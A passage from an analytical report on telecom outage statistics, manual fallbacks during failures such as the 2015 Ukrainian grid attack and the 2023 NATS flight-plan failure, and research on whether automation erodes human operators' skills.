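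Kuhn doesn't count these interventions, but the published totals may reflect them. On average, the 44 software outages each affected 118,200 customers and lasted 119 minutes. If size and length were unrelated, the total would have been about 620 million customer minutes. The actual total was 356 million, so the larger software outages must have tended to be shorter than the small ones. Staff dealing with the worst failures first would produce this pattern, although automatic recovery may explain some of it.

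Automatic recovery has a mixed record in the same data. About half of the software in a telephone switch existed to detect and correct errors, and Kuhn thought it worked very well. Yet 31 of the 44 software outages arose in recovery mode, while a switch was already handling another problem. A switch spends very little time recovering, so the risk per minute must have been far higher than in normal operation. AT&T's outage of January 1990 also began in a recovery procedure. The reports don't include the number of successful recoveries, so it is unknown how often recovery software made things worse.

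Kuhn attributes the network's reliability to loose coupling, in Perrow's sense. A call could take many routes, so losing one switch had little effect on the country as a whole. Switches searched for other routes automatically. When they ran out of alternatives, staff were useful because the system gave them time to rearrange the network, which they could sometimes do within minutes. By contrast, a failure of a few seconds can be fatal in the software that flies some aircraft.

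This flexibility made the network more complex. To find other routes, switches had to constantly exchange messages about which parts of the network were working, and the AT&T outage of 1990 spread through this kind of message. Kuhn judged that the looser coupling more than made up for the added complexity. That seems right for ordinary failures, where traffic can be routed around the damage, but less so for a fault that spreads through the messages. The two years Kuhn studied happened to include no such failure on a national scale.

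### The outages that fell outside the window

The count starts in April 1992, so it excludes the signalling failures of 1990 and 1991. The GAO survey covers those two years and is broader because it uses a lower threshold. It includes 1,006 outages that affected 69.3 million customers.

| | GAO, 1990–1991 | Kuhn, 1992–1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Outages | 1,006 | 303 |
| Outages with at least 30,000 customers affected, under the later reporting rule | 282 | About 300 |
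| Software's share of outages | 20% | 14% |
| Software's share of customers affected | 53% | 13% |

The number of reportable outages hardly changed between the two periods. Software's share of the customers affected fell by three-quarters, largely because the later data included no giant outages. One software outage in 1990, almost certainly AT&T's in January, accounts for 21.7 million of the 69.3 million affected customers in the GAO's data. The ten largest outages, 1% of the total, account for 54% of the customers affected.

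The effect on downtime would have been even greater. If 21.7 million customers lost service for nine hours, that outage caused up to 11.7 billion customer minutes of downtime, 33 times as much as all the software failures in Kuhn's study combined. Adding one outage of that size to Kuhn's data would raise software's share of downtime from 2% to 42%. About half of AT&T's calls still went through that day, so a fairer estimate might be half as many customer minutes, but that would still raise software's share to 27%.

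If a failure of this kind happens once in ten years on average, a two-year study has about an 82% chance of containing none. In most such studies, software would account for very little downtime, and in a few it would account for most of it. Each result would be correct for its own two years, but the long-run average depends mainly on an event that a typical study doesn't contain. Two years without such a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 1.5 a year.

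The reporting threshold has a limited effect on downtime figures. The GAO calculated that 282 of its outages would have met the 30,000-customer rule, and these included 77% of the customers affected. However, the rule excludes most of the small outages, many of which somebody contained in time.

Overloads are Kuhn's largest category and the least reliably measured. When a system is overloaded, calls in progress continue and only new ones fail, but the companies counted everyone the overloaded equipment served as affected, including people who never tried to make a call. Kuhn notes this overcounting and treats overloads as a consequence that companies accept when they don't build more capacity. If overloads are excluded, staff errors cause 25% of the remaining downtime and software causes 4%.

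### Recent figures from Europe

In the European Union, telephone and internet companies report serious incidents to national regulators, which pass the largest on to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) summarises 188 incidents from 2024, the highest number so far. ENISA measures their size in user hours, the number of users affected multiplied by the hours of outage.

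| Cause | Incidents | Share of incidents | User hours lost | Share of user hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 | 60% | 548 million | 31% |
| Human errors | 35 | 19% | 402 million | 23% |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 13% | 605 million | 35% |
| Malicious actions | 15 | 8% | 184 million | 11% |

Regulators also marked 65 of the incidents as failures by third parties, such as suppliers. Of these, 42 also appear in the table as system failures and 19 as human errors.

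The table's split between system failures and human errors depends heavily on how regulators classify faulty software changes and updates. These were the most damaging technical cause in 2024, with 29 incidents and 524 million user hours, and regulators filed some under each heading. They make up 341 million of the 402 million hours in the human error category and 183 million hours in the system failure category. If every faulty change counted as a human error, that category would total about 585 million hours, a third of all hours, but if every one counted as a system failure, it would total about 61 million, or less than 4%. These estimates are rough because an incident can have several technical causes.

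Kuhn's results also depend on which mistakes count as staff errors. Kuhn put eight botched software upgrades in that category, and they caused 871 million customer minutes of downtime, more than twice as much as all 44 software failures. Botched upgrades, mismatched versions and wrong data entries together caused 7% of all downtime. Moving them to the software category would raise software's share of downtime from 2% to 9% and halve the share from staff errors.

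Combining program faults with faulty changes allows a rough comparison over time. Together they caused about 9% of the downtime in Kuhn's data, or 16% if overloads are excluded. In ENISA's figures, they caused about 75% of the user hours lost in 2023 and 38% in 2024. Software and changes to it probably cause a larger share of lost service than they used to, though the two sources differ in their thresholds, countries and services.

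The European totals vary widely from year to year, as one would expect if a few incidents dominate them. Between 2023 and 2024, system failures rose from 96 to 113, while the user hours lost to them fell from 3,439 million to 548 million. Naydenov and colleagues suggest that networks may be growing more resilient, but such a large drop in one year could equally mean that 2023 had one or two enormous failures and 2024 did not.

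### How national regulators count

Liljegren and Blomström (2026), in *Incident- och tillsynsrapport inom området säker kommunikation 2025*, report 28 serious incidents in Sweden in 2025. They attribute 14 to system failures, eight to third parties and one to a human mistake, a severed cable. Faulty updates contributed to 11 of the 28. The report classifies all 11 as system or third-party failures, although it notes that human mistakes and misjudgements caused some of the problems during update work. Only one of the 28 incidents was large enough to report to ENISA.

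The Swedish regulator also disagrees with companies about what a human error is. Companies regularly blame human mistakes when their staff confuse one customer with another and reveal private information. Liljegren and Blomström argue that mistakes this frequent indicate poor procedures. They attribute 233 of the year's privacy incidents to weak organisation and 31 to individual mistakes.

The mix of causes is different elsewhere. Mobile Europe's *Romania's telcos are fixing faults faster* reports that Romania's regulator counted 861 incidents in 2024, more than four times ENISA's total for the whole continent. The regulator attributed 798 of them to external causes such as power cuts and only 40 to system errors. External causes also led in Portugal in 2025, where the blackout of 28 April accounts for much of the total of 14.6 million affected subscribers, according to Lisboeta News' *Anacom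 reports a 6% increase in security incidents in 2025, reaching 87* (2026). System failures make up 60% of incidents in ENISA's figures, 50% in Sweden's and 5% in Romania's. The countries are evidently counting different things, since Romanian equipment is unlikely to be twelve times as dependable as the European average.

Britain's figures show that changes in how incidents are recorded can affect outage trends. Ofcom (2026), the communications regulator, received 616 reports of non-malicious incidents in the year to September 2025, down from 1,518 the year before. It attributes much of the fall to the move from the old copper telephone network to internet-based calls, and some to changes in how companies rank incidents. Most reports concerned system failures or failures by third parties. Ofcom includes faulty network changes among system failures. It says customers had trouble reaching the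 emergency services during two nationwide disruptions that year, at Three in June and at BT and EE in July. The incident count gives each of these disruptions the same weight as a small fault that resolved itself.

ENISA also publishes wider statistics that cover energy, health and other sectors. In *Incident Reporting* (2026), Otmar Lendl of CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency response team, argues that adding up national figures is fairly pointless if countries report differently, and that the results are not fit for decisions. For example, ENISA recorded 753 system failures and 466 malicious actions in 2024, but 447 and 941 in 2025. Lendl suspects that new reporting rules explain the reversal, but this can't be checked from the published data.

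Losses from human error are no steadier from year to year. Across all sectors, ENISA reports 97 incidents caused by human error in 2020, with 383 million user hours lost, and 89 in 2021, with 4,677 million lost. Lost hours rose twelvefold even though there were slightly fewer incidents. In 2022 the total fell to 681 million hours. A government that judged its network staff by a single year's figures would reach a different conclusion the next year.

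### Whether fewer people would mean fewer outages

Even perfect statistics of this kind would count the outages that people caused but not the ones they prevented. Suppose a network develops 1,000 faults a year. Staff stop 950 of them before customers notice, and cause 30 outages themselves. The annual report will show 80 outages, 38% due to human error. A manager who removed the staff would eliminate those 30 outages but would need an automatic system to catch nearly all of the 950 faults that staff had been stopping.

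Regulators rarely receive reports of faults that people or machines contained. Only one of ENISA's 188 telecom incidents in 2024 was a near miss. Ofcom receives reports of many small incidents that ended automatically or after a remote reset, but companies don't have to analyse them, so Ofcom lists them without a cause. These are the cases that would show how often people or machines contain a fault. In Sweden, engineers found some software faults only by chance or because customers rang to complain.

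In Kuhn's data, staff errors accounted for about 2.3 billion customer minutes of outage over two years, and hardware and software failures for 1.6 billion. By a rough estimate, an automatic system that eliminated every staff error would bring no net gain if it made hardware and software failures last two and a half times as long. Those failures would then last about six hours on average, up from less than two and a half. Several of the outages in which staff could not see or reach their equipment lasted more than six hours.

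A single rare failure could also cancel the gain. Staff errors caused about 1.2 billion customer minutes of lost service a year. An automatic system that made none of these errors, but had one outage as large as AT&T's in 1990 every ten years, would lose about as much service in the long run. With the lower estimate for the 1990 outage, the break-even rate is one every five years. Most two-year studies would record only the improvement, so the company's good results would be almost no evidence about the risk it had taken on.

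These statistics do not show that keeping human operators is safer. Staff errors were the largest source of downtime within the companies' control, and software that made fewer errors without adding a shared weakness would be an improvement. Testing whether human operators make networks safer would require comparing similar networks with different staffing levels over many years, using records of the number of changes made and faults caught on each. The regulators' reports contain hardly any of this information.

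In the United States, the FCC's reporting system records some of the missing detail. It has separate entries for an outage's root cause, direct cause and contributing factors, which could help to separate a programmer's mistake from a technician's. But according to the *Network Outage Reporting System Information Sharing User Manual* (2022), the FCC shares the reports only with government agencies that have public safety duties, and those agencies must keep them confidential. Researchers outside government therefore can't read today's reports one by one, as Kuhn could with those of the early 1990s.

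## Falling back to manual work in power, industry and air traffic

Network staff ended the telephone outages by repairing, restarting or isolating machines. They could not connect calls by hand because the switchboards were gone. Other industries have kept more of their manual equipment and skills, and some have had to use them at short notice. Ukrainian power companies did so in 2015, an aluminium producer in 2019, hospitals in San Diego in 2021, and British air traffic control in 2023. People kept some service going in all four cases, but how much depended heavily on the kind of work they took over.

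### Closing breakers by hand in Ukraine

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of computers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the American government's team for industrial control systems, is based on interviews with the companies' staff. Some operators lost the use of their keyboards and mice and could only watch the attackers work on their screens. The American government later blamed Russian state hackers, according to a 2021 update to the alert's public version.

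The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They changed passwords, wiped computers, and scheduled power cuts for the companies' own data centres. They overwrote the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely, even from a repaired workstation. One company lost its internal telephone links to its substations, and thousands of bogus calls swamped another's call centre.

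Technicians therefore drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Customers had power again within three to six hours. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, reports that one company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations for three hours. It also gives a total of at least 27 for all three companies, which must be too low. ICS-CERT's figure of more than 50 is more plausible.

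The companies had no plan for an attack that used their own control systems against them. Their networks were automated enough for an attacker to open breakers remotely, but their crews still knew how to close them. ICS-CERT credits the companies' quick recovery to their experience of operating the network manually, and warns that American infrastructure generally relies more on automation. That explanation is plausible, but it comes from interviews, and there was no similar company without such experience to compare them with.

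The job was also limited, because a breaker stayed closed once a technician had closed it, and the crew could drive on to the next substation. Neither ICS-CERT nor E-ISAC gives the number of crews. If each substation took an hour, including the drive, ten crews could have restored 50 substations in five hours. They would have needed more than two days for 500, so manual restoration might have been far too slow after an attack on a much larger area.

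The three companies failed together, coming under attack within 30 minutes of one another, even though each used different software to manage its network. The attackers had probably been inside for more than six months, long enough to learn each system. They had entered with stolen passwords through connections that apparently required no second proof of identity, and this shared weakness mattered more than the differences in software.

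The number of customers with electricity was back to normal on the first evening, but all three companies were still running under what ICS-CERT called "constrained operations" in March 2016, more than ten weeks after the attack. The attack had wiped computers and ruined communication devices, so staff probably had to do on site some of the switching that a dispatcher used to do from a screen.

### Norsk Hydro's plants on paper

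Making goods to order is harder to do by hand, because the work never finishes. On 19 March 2019, ransomware struck Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries. Ransomware is a program that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment. The company disconnected its plants from the network to stop the program spreading, refused to pay, and told the plants to work manually where they could.

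The results varied with how much each plant depended on the company's computers. Hydro's smelters, which produce the raw metal, kept up normal output with more manual work. Its extrusion plants press aluminium into shapes to order, so staff need to know the shape, alloy and customer for each job. They worked from paper orders, and at some plants retired employees returned to show their colleagues the older methods.

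According to Hydro's updates at the time, the extrusion division was producing about half its normal output two days after the attack and 70 to 80% after a week, though the part that makes window and façade systems was still almost at a standstill. Hydro put the cost of the first week at 300 to 350 million kroner, mostly in the extrusion business.

Manual work can't account for all of the rise from 50% to more than 70%, because Hydro was restoring its computers over the same days. The 50% figure is the better guide to what the plants could do without those computers. Unlike a power company or a hospital, a factory can also make the simplest products first, deliver the others late, and make up some of the lost output afterwards.

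### Hospitals that sent patients elsewhere

Scripps Health, which runs several hospitals in San Diego, discovered a ransomware attack on 1 May 2021 and lost access to its electronic records for about four weeks. Staff wrote notes, prescriptions and test orders on paper. The hospitals stayed open, but they postponed appointments and diverted many ambulances.

The best measurements of the effect come from hospitals that the attack did not touch. The emergency physician Christian Dameff and colleagues published a study in 2023 of two nearby emergency departments, comparing the four weeks before the attack with the four weeks that followed its start:

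| At the two neighbouring departments | Before | During |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 |
| Arrivals by ambulance | 1,741 | 2,354 |
| Patients who left without seeing a doctor | 158 | 360 |
| Median time in the waiting room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Emergency alerts for a suspected stroke | 59 | 102 |

A 15% rise in visits more than doubled the number of people who gave up waiting. A nearly full department has little room for its neighbour's patients, so a modest increase in arrivals can greatly increase delays.

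The attack may not account for the whole rise. In the four weeks after the disruption, visits fell only to about 239 a day, still well above the original 218, so the departments were probably getting busier anyway. The study also can't show what share of its normal work Scripps managed on paper. It does show that the fallback depended on other hospitals' spare capacity as well as on paper records. That capacity would not have been available if the same fault had stopped every hospital in the city.

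Paper procedures can also fail inside a hospital. In a 2018 study, Larsen and colleagues examined 76 patient-safety reports about computer outages. In nearly half of them, the procedures for working without computers were missing or staff had not followed them. Staff file such reports when something goes wrong, so this share does not show how often paper procedures fail overall. About half of the reports concerned laboratory tests, where a sample, a patient's name and a result have to stay matched as they pass between several people.

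### The flight plan that stopped British air traffic control's computers

The British air traffic failure of 28 August 2023 has the most detailed public record of the four, including how fast people worked. Airlines file a plan for each flight, listing points along its route. A computer system at the Swanwick control centre in Hampshire picks out the British part of each route and passes it on for controllers to use. NATS, the company that runs the service, kept a primary system and a backup in separate rooms with separate power supplies.

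At 08:32 that Monday, a public holiday, the primary system received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It searched for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace and selected one with the code DVL. That code is used for both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota, and the airline's filed plan contained only Devil's Lake. The aircraft therefore appeared to leave British airspace before entering it. The system shut down to avoid sending controllers false information. The backup, which ran the same software, received the same plan and also shut down. Both had stopped within 20 seconds, much as AT&T's duplicate processors had failed one after the other in 1990.

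Martin Rolfe, the head of NATS, called this a "one in 15 million" event, as reported in The Independent's *Air traffic control chaos due to error with ‘one in 15 million’*. The system had handled about 15 million plans in its five years of service, so a fault with those odds would stop it about once every five years, which is not especially rare for a national service.

NATS found in June 2024 that the original 2018 software would have set the flight plan aside for a person to deal with and carried on with the others, according to an addendum to the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which an independent panel wrote for Britain's aviation regulator. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, had rewritten the program in 2021 to suit changes in Scottish airspace, and the new version lacked the check that did this. Nobody at NATS knew this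 in 2023. The old version also might not have worked with the new airspace, and a rollback helps only if someone has kept an earlier version that works with the current network.

### Seven terminals for 750 plans an hour

Staff at Swanwick began entering flight data by hand as soon as the systems stopped. They had seven terminals, which they normally used to correct the few plans that the automatic system rejected. This routine work had kept the equipment and the skill in use. The control centre at Prestwick in Scotland also had terminals, but its staff made only minor edits and were not trained to enter whole plans.

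The CAA's panel puts the manual rate at about 60 plans an hour, or one every seven minutes at each terminal. The automatic system handled 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour and about 900 at peak times. With 750 as the normal load, people could do 8% of the work. If plans arrive at a rate *a* and staff enter them at a rate *m*, the number waiting after *t* hours is (*a* − *m*) × *t*. Here it grows by 690 an hour:

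| Hours after the failure | Plans received | Entered by hand | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 60 | 690 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 120 | 1,380 |
| 3 | 2,250 | 180 | 2,070 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 240 | 2,760 |
| 5 | 3,750 | 300 | 3,450 |
| 6 | 4,500 | 360 | 4,140 |

The automatic system was down for just under six hours. If airlines had kept filing plans at the usual rate, 4,140 would have been waiting after six hours. Clearing them by hand at 60 an hour would have taken 69 hours, even if no new ones arrived. The Independent gives a lower average load of about 400 plans an hour, which would still have left more than 2,000 waiting.

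Once repaired, the machine processed the next four hours of flight plans in about nine minutes, according to NATS's preliminary report. If there were 3,000 plans, it was working at 20,000 an hour, more than 25 times its normal load. A machine with that much spare capacity can stop for hours and catch up in minutes, whereas people who can do only 8% of the work fall further behind for as long as the outage lasts, however well they do it.

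### Why the manual work kept growing

The system that feeds NATS controllers' screens held flight plans for the next four hours, so controllers had nearly all the data they needed at first. But airlines change routes and departure times, and aircraft fly faster or slower than expected. The automatic system normally entered these changes. Without it, the stored plans became less accurate every hour, and staff had to correct them as well as enter new ones.

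NATS's final report explains why a larger store would have helped little. By the fourth hour, most of the plans controllers needed were either new or out of date, and a larger store would only have held more plans in need of correction. NATS told the panel that it would have to restrict flights after about two hours whatever the size of the store. On the day, some of its own staff did not understand this and thought restrictions could wait until the four hours had nearly run out.

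The restrictions started at 11:00, with a limit of 360 flights an hour for the whole country. NATS estimated that this was about 75% of expected demand, which implies demand of about 480 flights an hour. The limit fell to 60 at 12:30, as the stored plans ran out, and to 30 at 13:00.

The last limit was only half the number of plans that staff could enter in an hour. Much of their time went to aircraft already in the air. Restrictions could delay departures from European airports but not flights from farther away. Neighbouring control centres sent more and more messages about aircraft due to reach Britain within 30 to 40 minutes, and staff had to deal with these first. Airlines also respond to disruption by filing new routes and times, which adds to the queue that caused the disruption.

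Reducing demand kept the manual system safe, and NATS found no safety incidents resulting from the failure. Its staff also looked for individual flights they could safely let through, and exempted 365 from the restrictions. That day, 5,592 flights used British airspace, 74% of the 7,536 forecast. That share is far above 8% because the failure affected only part of the day, the stored plans covered the first hours of the failure, and long-haul flights kept arriving.

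The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. NATS lifted the last restriction at 18:03, but by then airlines had cancelled so many flights that controllers had little to do. At 20:30 they expected four arrivals an hour at Gatwick, compared with the usual figure of about 20. Bristol Airport was still dealing with displaced crews and aircraft a week later.

Airlines could not catch up the way the computer did. If aircraft normally flew 90% full and airlines cancelled a quarter of one day's flights, the stranded passengers would need more than two days' worth of empty seats, and many of those seats would be on the wrong routes.

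### More typists, or an earlier telephone call

The panel asked NATS what it would take for people to do most of the automatic system's work. NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff, available around the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, could reach 80% of the system's capacity for £10.75 million a year. The staffing figure looks reasonable because, at the rate achieved in 2023, handling 80% of the system's 750 plans an hour would need about 70 terminals, 63 more than Swanwick had. Each terminal would need several people to cover all the shifts.

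The panel put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million. The extra staff could not have prevented all of it, because a fifth of the capacity would still have been missing. Even if they had, they would have covered their cost only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also expected so much typing to cause more errors and an unacceptable safety risk. The staff would have had almost nothing to practise on between failures. The panel agreed that full manual cover was not justified, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

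A faster repair would have been much cheaper. The engineers on duty restarted the software without success. A specialist helped remotely from 09:06, then travelled to Swanwick through heavy traffic, arriving at 11:47. Restarting the hardware did not work either, because the plan for the Paris flight was still at the front of a queue in a neighbouring system, which sent it again whenever the two reconnected. NATS first spoke to the manufacturer at 12:39. By 12:58, the manufacturer's engineers had told the staff how to move the waiting messages out of the queue, although nobody yet knew why that plan caused the failure.

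Testing and restarting took another hour and a half, partly because a server could not verify an engineer's correct password. If NATS had called the manufacturer at 09:30 and everything else had taken as long, automatic processing would have resumed at about 11:20, more than an hour before the stored plans ran out. This estimate may be too optimistic, because NATS engineers had ruled out several causes by 12:39. But NATS's procedure was to try each level of support in turn, with no time limit for moving to the next, and this used up the four hours the buffer provided.

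The stored plans and the typists were therefore most useful for allowing time for a repair. Manual work at 8% of capacity is a poor substitute for a machine over six hours, but combined with the stored plans it might have been enough for two hours.

### Which fallbacks worked, and what they needed

Manually closing breakers places very different demands on staff than manually entering flight plans. In Ukraine, the amount of work was fixed, so a few people could finish it given enough time. At Swanwick, new work arrived every minute, so staff had to keep up with it or reduce the rate at which it arrived. Hydro could delay its customers' orders. Scripps could postpone appointments, but it needed other hospitals to take emergencies such as heart attacks.

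The table adds these cases to the telephone failures.

| Fallback | Where it helped | What it depended on | Where it failed or fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | AT&T in 1990; AT&T Mobility in 2024 | A sound earlier version, and a way to reach the equipment | Rogers in 2022 could not reach its routers or tell which change to reverse; AT&T Mobility's phones then overloaded the network as they reconnected |
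| Shedding load | Appeals to callers in 1918; fewer signalling messages at AT&T in 1990; flight limits in 2023 | The power to refuse or delay demand, and users who could wait or go elsewhere | Aircraft already in flight in 2023; crowded neighbouring hospitals in 2021 |
| An older or different system | Dial exchanges during the 1947 strike; possibly the older signalling system in 1990 | Equipment still in service that did not share the fault | The backup at Swanwick ran the same software; Optus's 3G towers kept phones from looking for another network in 2023 |
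| A rival's network | MCI and Sprint in 1990; some emergency calls in 2022; San Diego's other hospitals in 2021 | Spare capacity, and customers or phones that knew when and how to switch | AT&T's operators withheld the access codes at first; many phones stayed on failed networks in 2022, 2023 and 2025 |
| Manual work | Supervisors at switchboards in 1947; Ukraine in 2015; Norsk Hydro in 2019 | Working manual controls or paper records, people with recent practice, and a task small enough for them | Managers fell behind in another 1940s telephone strike; Swanwick could enter 60 plans an hour out of 750 |

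Several recoveries needed more than one of the fallbacks in the table. Manual entry at Swanwick would have been unsafe without flight limits, and paper records in San Diego would have been much more dangerous without other hospitals to take patients. A company that tests each fallback separately could miss this. It might find that its staff can work on paper and that its neighbours will accept its customers, but not check whether the neighbours use the same software and would fail on the same day.

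The table probably makes fallbacks look better than they are, because organisations have more reason to describe a successful recovery than a failed one. A factory that tried to work on paper and gave up would be unlikely to publish an account of it. Hydro won praise for its openness, and E-ISAC congratulated the Ukrainian companies. NATS listed seven "positive outcomes" in its own report and classed its lack of an up-to-date map of how its systems connect as a minor finding, though the panel considered it major.

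Small successes are missing too, as they were from the telephone statistics. NATS reports that only two of its technical failures delayed flights in the first ten months of 2023. The August failure caused about 65,000 minutes of delay. The other, in June, forced controllers to coordinate manually with centres outside Britain and caused about 12,400 minutes. Staff handled the rest without airlines noticing.

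## Do people keep the skill to take over?

The technicians who closed breakers in Ukraine and the staff who entered flight plans at Swanwick already knew the work they took over. Automation can make such people scarcer, because those who stay get less practice and companies may employ fewer of them. Researchers have looked for loss of skill among pilots, doctors and students, with mixed results, but tests of individuals can't detect a fall in the number of skilled people employed.

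### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, set out the problem for industrial plants and aircraft. The argument has four steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, which are mostly the routine ones.
2. People keep the rest. They watch the machine, and take over when it meets something it can't handle.
3. The routine work was also their practice. Without it, their control becomes clumsier and their knowledge of the process harder to recall.
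4. They have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual just when they have less.

People who take over suddenly also lack a picture of what the system is doing. Bainbridge notes that plant operators working by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Monitoring doesn't replace this preparation, because even a motivated person loses concentration after about half an hour of watching a screen on which little happens.

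The staff of early automated plants had learned by running the process manually, and Bainbridge warned that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their staff would rarely have to step in.

Some network operators have already taken the first two steps with AI agents. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a system that resolves well-understood incidents about a hundred times faster than people did, so engineers can concentrate on new kinds of failure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the third step will follow, and that people who rely on agents will become worse at overseeing them. The argument is persuasive, but a manager can't learn from it how quickly skills fade or which ones fade first.

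### Which skills airline pilots kept

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They flew some stretches with the automation on and others with parts of it off.

The pilots could still fly well by hand. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the aids off, but the group stayed on course in 47 of 48 assignments when flying the arrival that way. They missed somewhat more speed and altitude targets than with the autopilot on, but the difference during the arrival was not statistically significant.

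The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight. None of them practised navigating without the flight computer, and when they had to do it, only one completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged when to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that announces instrument failures, then made instruments fail. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not identify the problem in time. Twelve followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, although another altimeter in the cockpit was correct. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of the group triggered it at least four times.

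Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots before they began using automation, so some of these weaknesses may have been there all along. A 1971 experiment they cite supports their interpretation. Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to a set standard, then retested them after four months without flying. The pilots had mostly kept their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had declined significantly.

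If the same pattern holds for network staff, they may remember how to close a breaker or restart a router longer than they remember how to find the faulty one. Diagnosis was the slow part of recovering from the 2022 Rogers outage, though partly because error logs were missing.

Attention may matter as well as practice. An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots could keep their mental skills by actively following what the automation does, but they doubt whether people can stay focused on a system that seldom fails.

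### Doctors who lost their AI assistant

Medicine provides evidence from real work. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres used the software only on some dates, so doctors still did many examinations without it.

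The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes at about the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients included more men and were slightly younger. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they could not adjust for differences they had not recorded. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical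 reasoning, gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation. A comparison group of similar centres that had not introduced the software would have helped to rule out these explanations.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects other published objections. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, and the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had the software. Either the software helped too little to make up for a real decline in the doctors' performance, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

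The best 2026 study of the question found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

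| Detection rate | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on days when the software was off |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after its removal |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after its removal |

Neither Norwegian group's final detection rate differed significantly from its first. The experienced doctors' rate could still have fallen to about 23%, within the margin of error. They also detected no more with the software than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. The less experienced doctors did the last phase an average of about 17 months after the first, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some loss of skill.

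Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right if the effect is temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped and could readjust. A temporary effect would be reassuring for a hospital that gives up its software permanently, but much less so for one whose software fails overnight, because its doctors would have to work without it immediately. Most of the Norwegian doctors' final results are averages over 80 or more examinations, which could conceal a poor start.

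### People who learn with AI from the start

Bainbridge's concern about later generations needs a different kind of test, because people can't lose a skill they never acquired. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reviews several studies of learners. In one, 52 software developers learned a new programming library, some with AI assistance. Those with AI averaged about 50% on a later quiz, and those without it averaged 67%.

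*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments in which AI improved people's results while they had it. In one experiment with 585 participants, those who had used AI on fraction problems solved fewer than the others after it was removed. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the opposite result from an experiment with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised later unaided scores, and most of the gain remained after a week. Participants who had asked for explanations kept their gains, while those who had asked for finished text lost them.

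These were short experiments on problems quite unlike running a network, and people chose how to use the AI, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. *When AI performs, what remains?* reports a more encouraging finding from an actual workplace. When the AI system went down, customer-support agents kept part of the productivity they had gained from it, so they had presumably learned something from using it.

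### How quickly people respond

A skilled person can still be too slow to take over. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, randomly assigned 204 students to two versions of a simulated air traffic control task. In one, the computer highlighted aircraft that might come too close to each other and left the students to judge and act. In the other, it resolved the conflicts itself. In both versions, the computer missed six of 30 conflicts without warning.

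The students who had been doing more of the work themselves resolved the missed conflicts faster. Everyone had learned the task that same day, so years of disuse can't explain the difference. It more likely arose because the other group was paying less attention and had done less of the task in the previous hour. Because the students were randomly assigned, this is better evidence of cause than the Polish study. However, they were beginners, and a real control system that missed a fifth of all conflicts would not stay in use.

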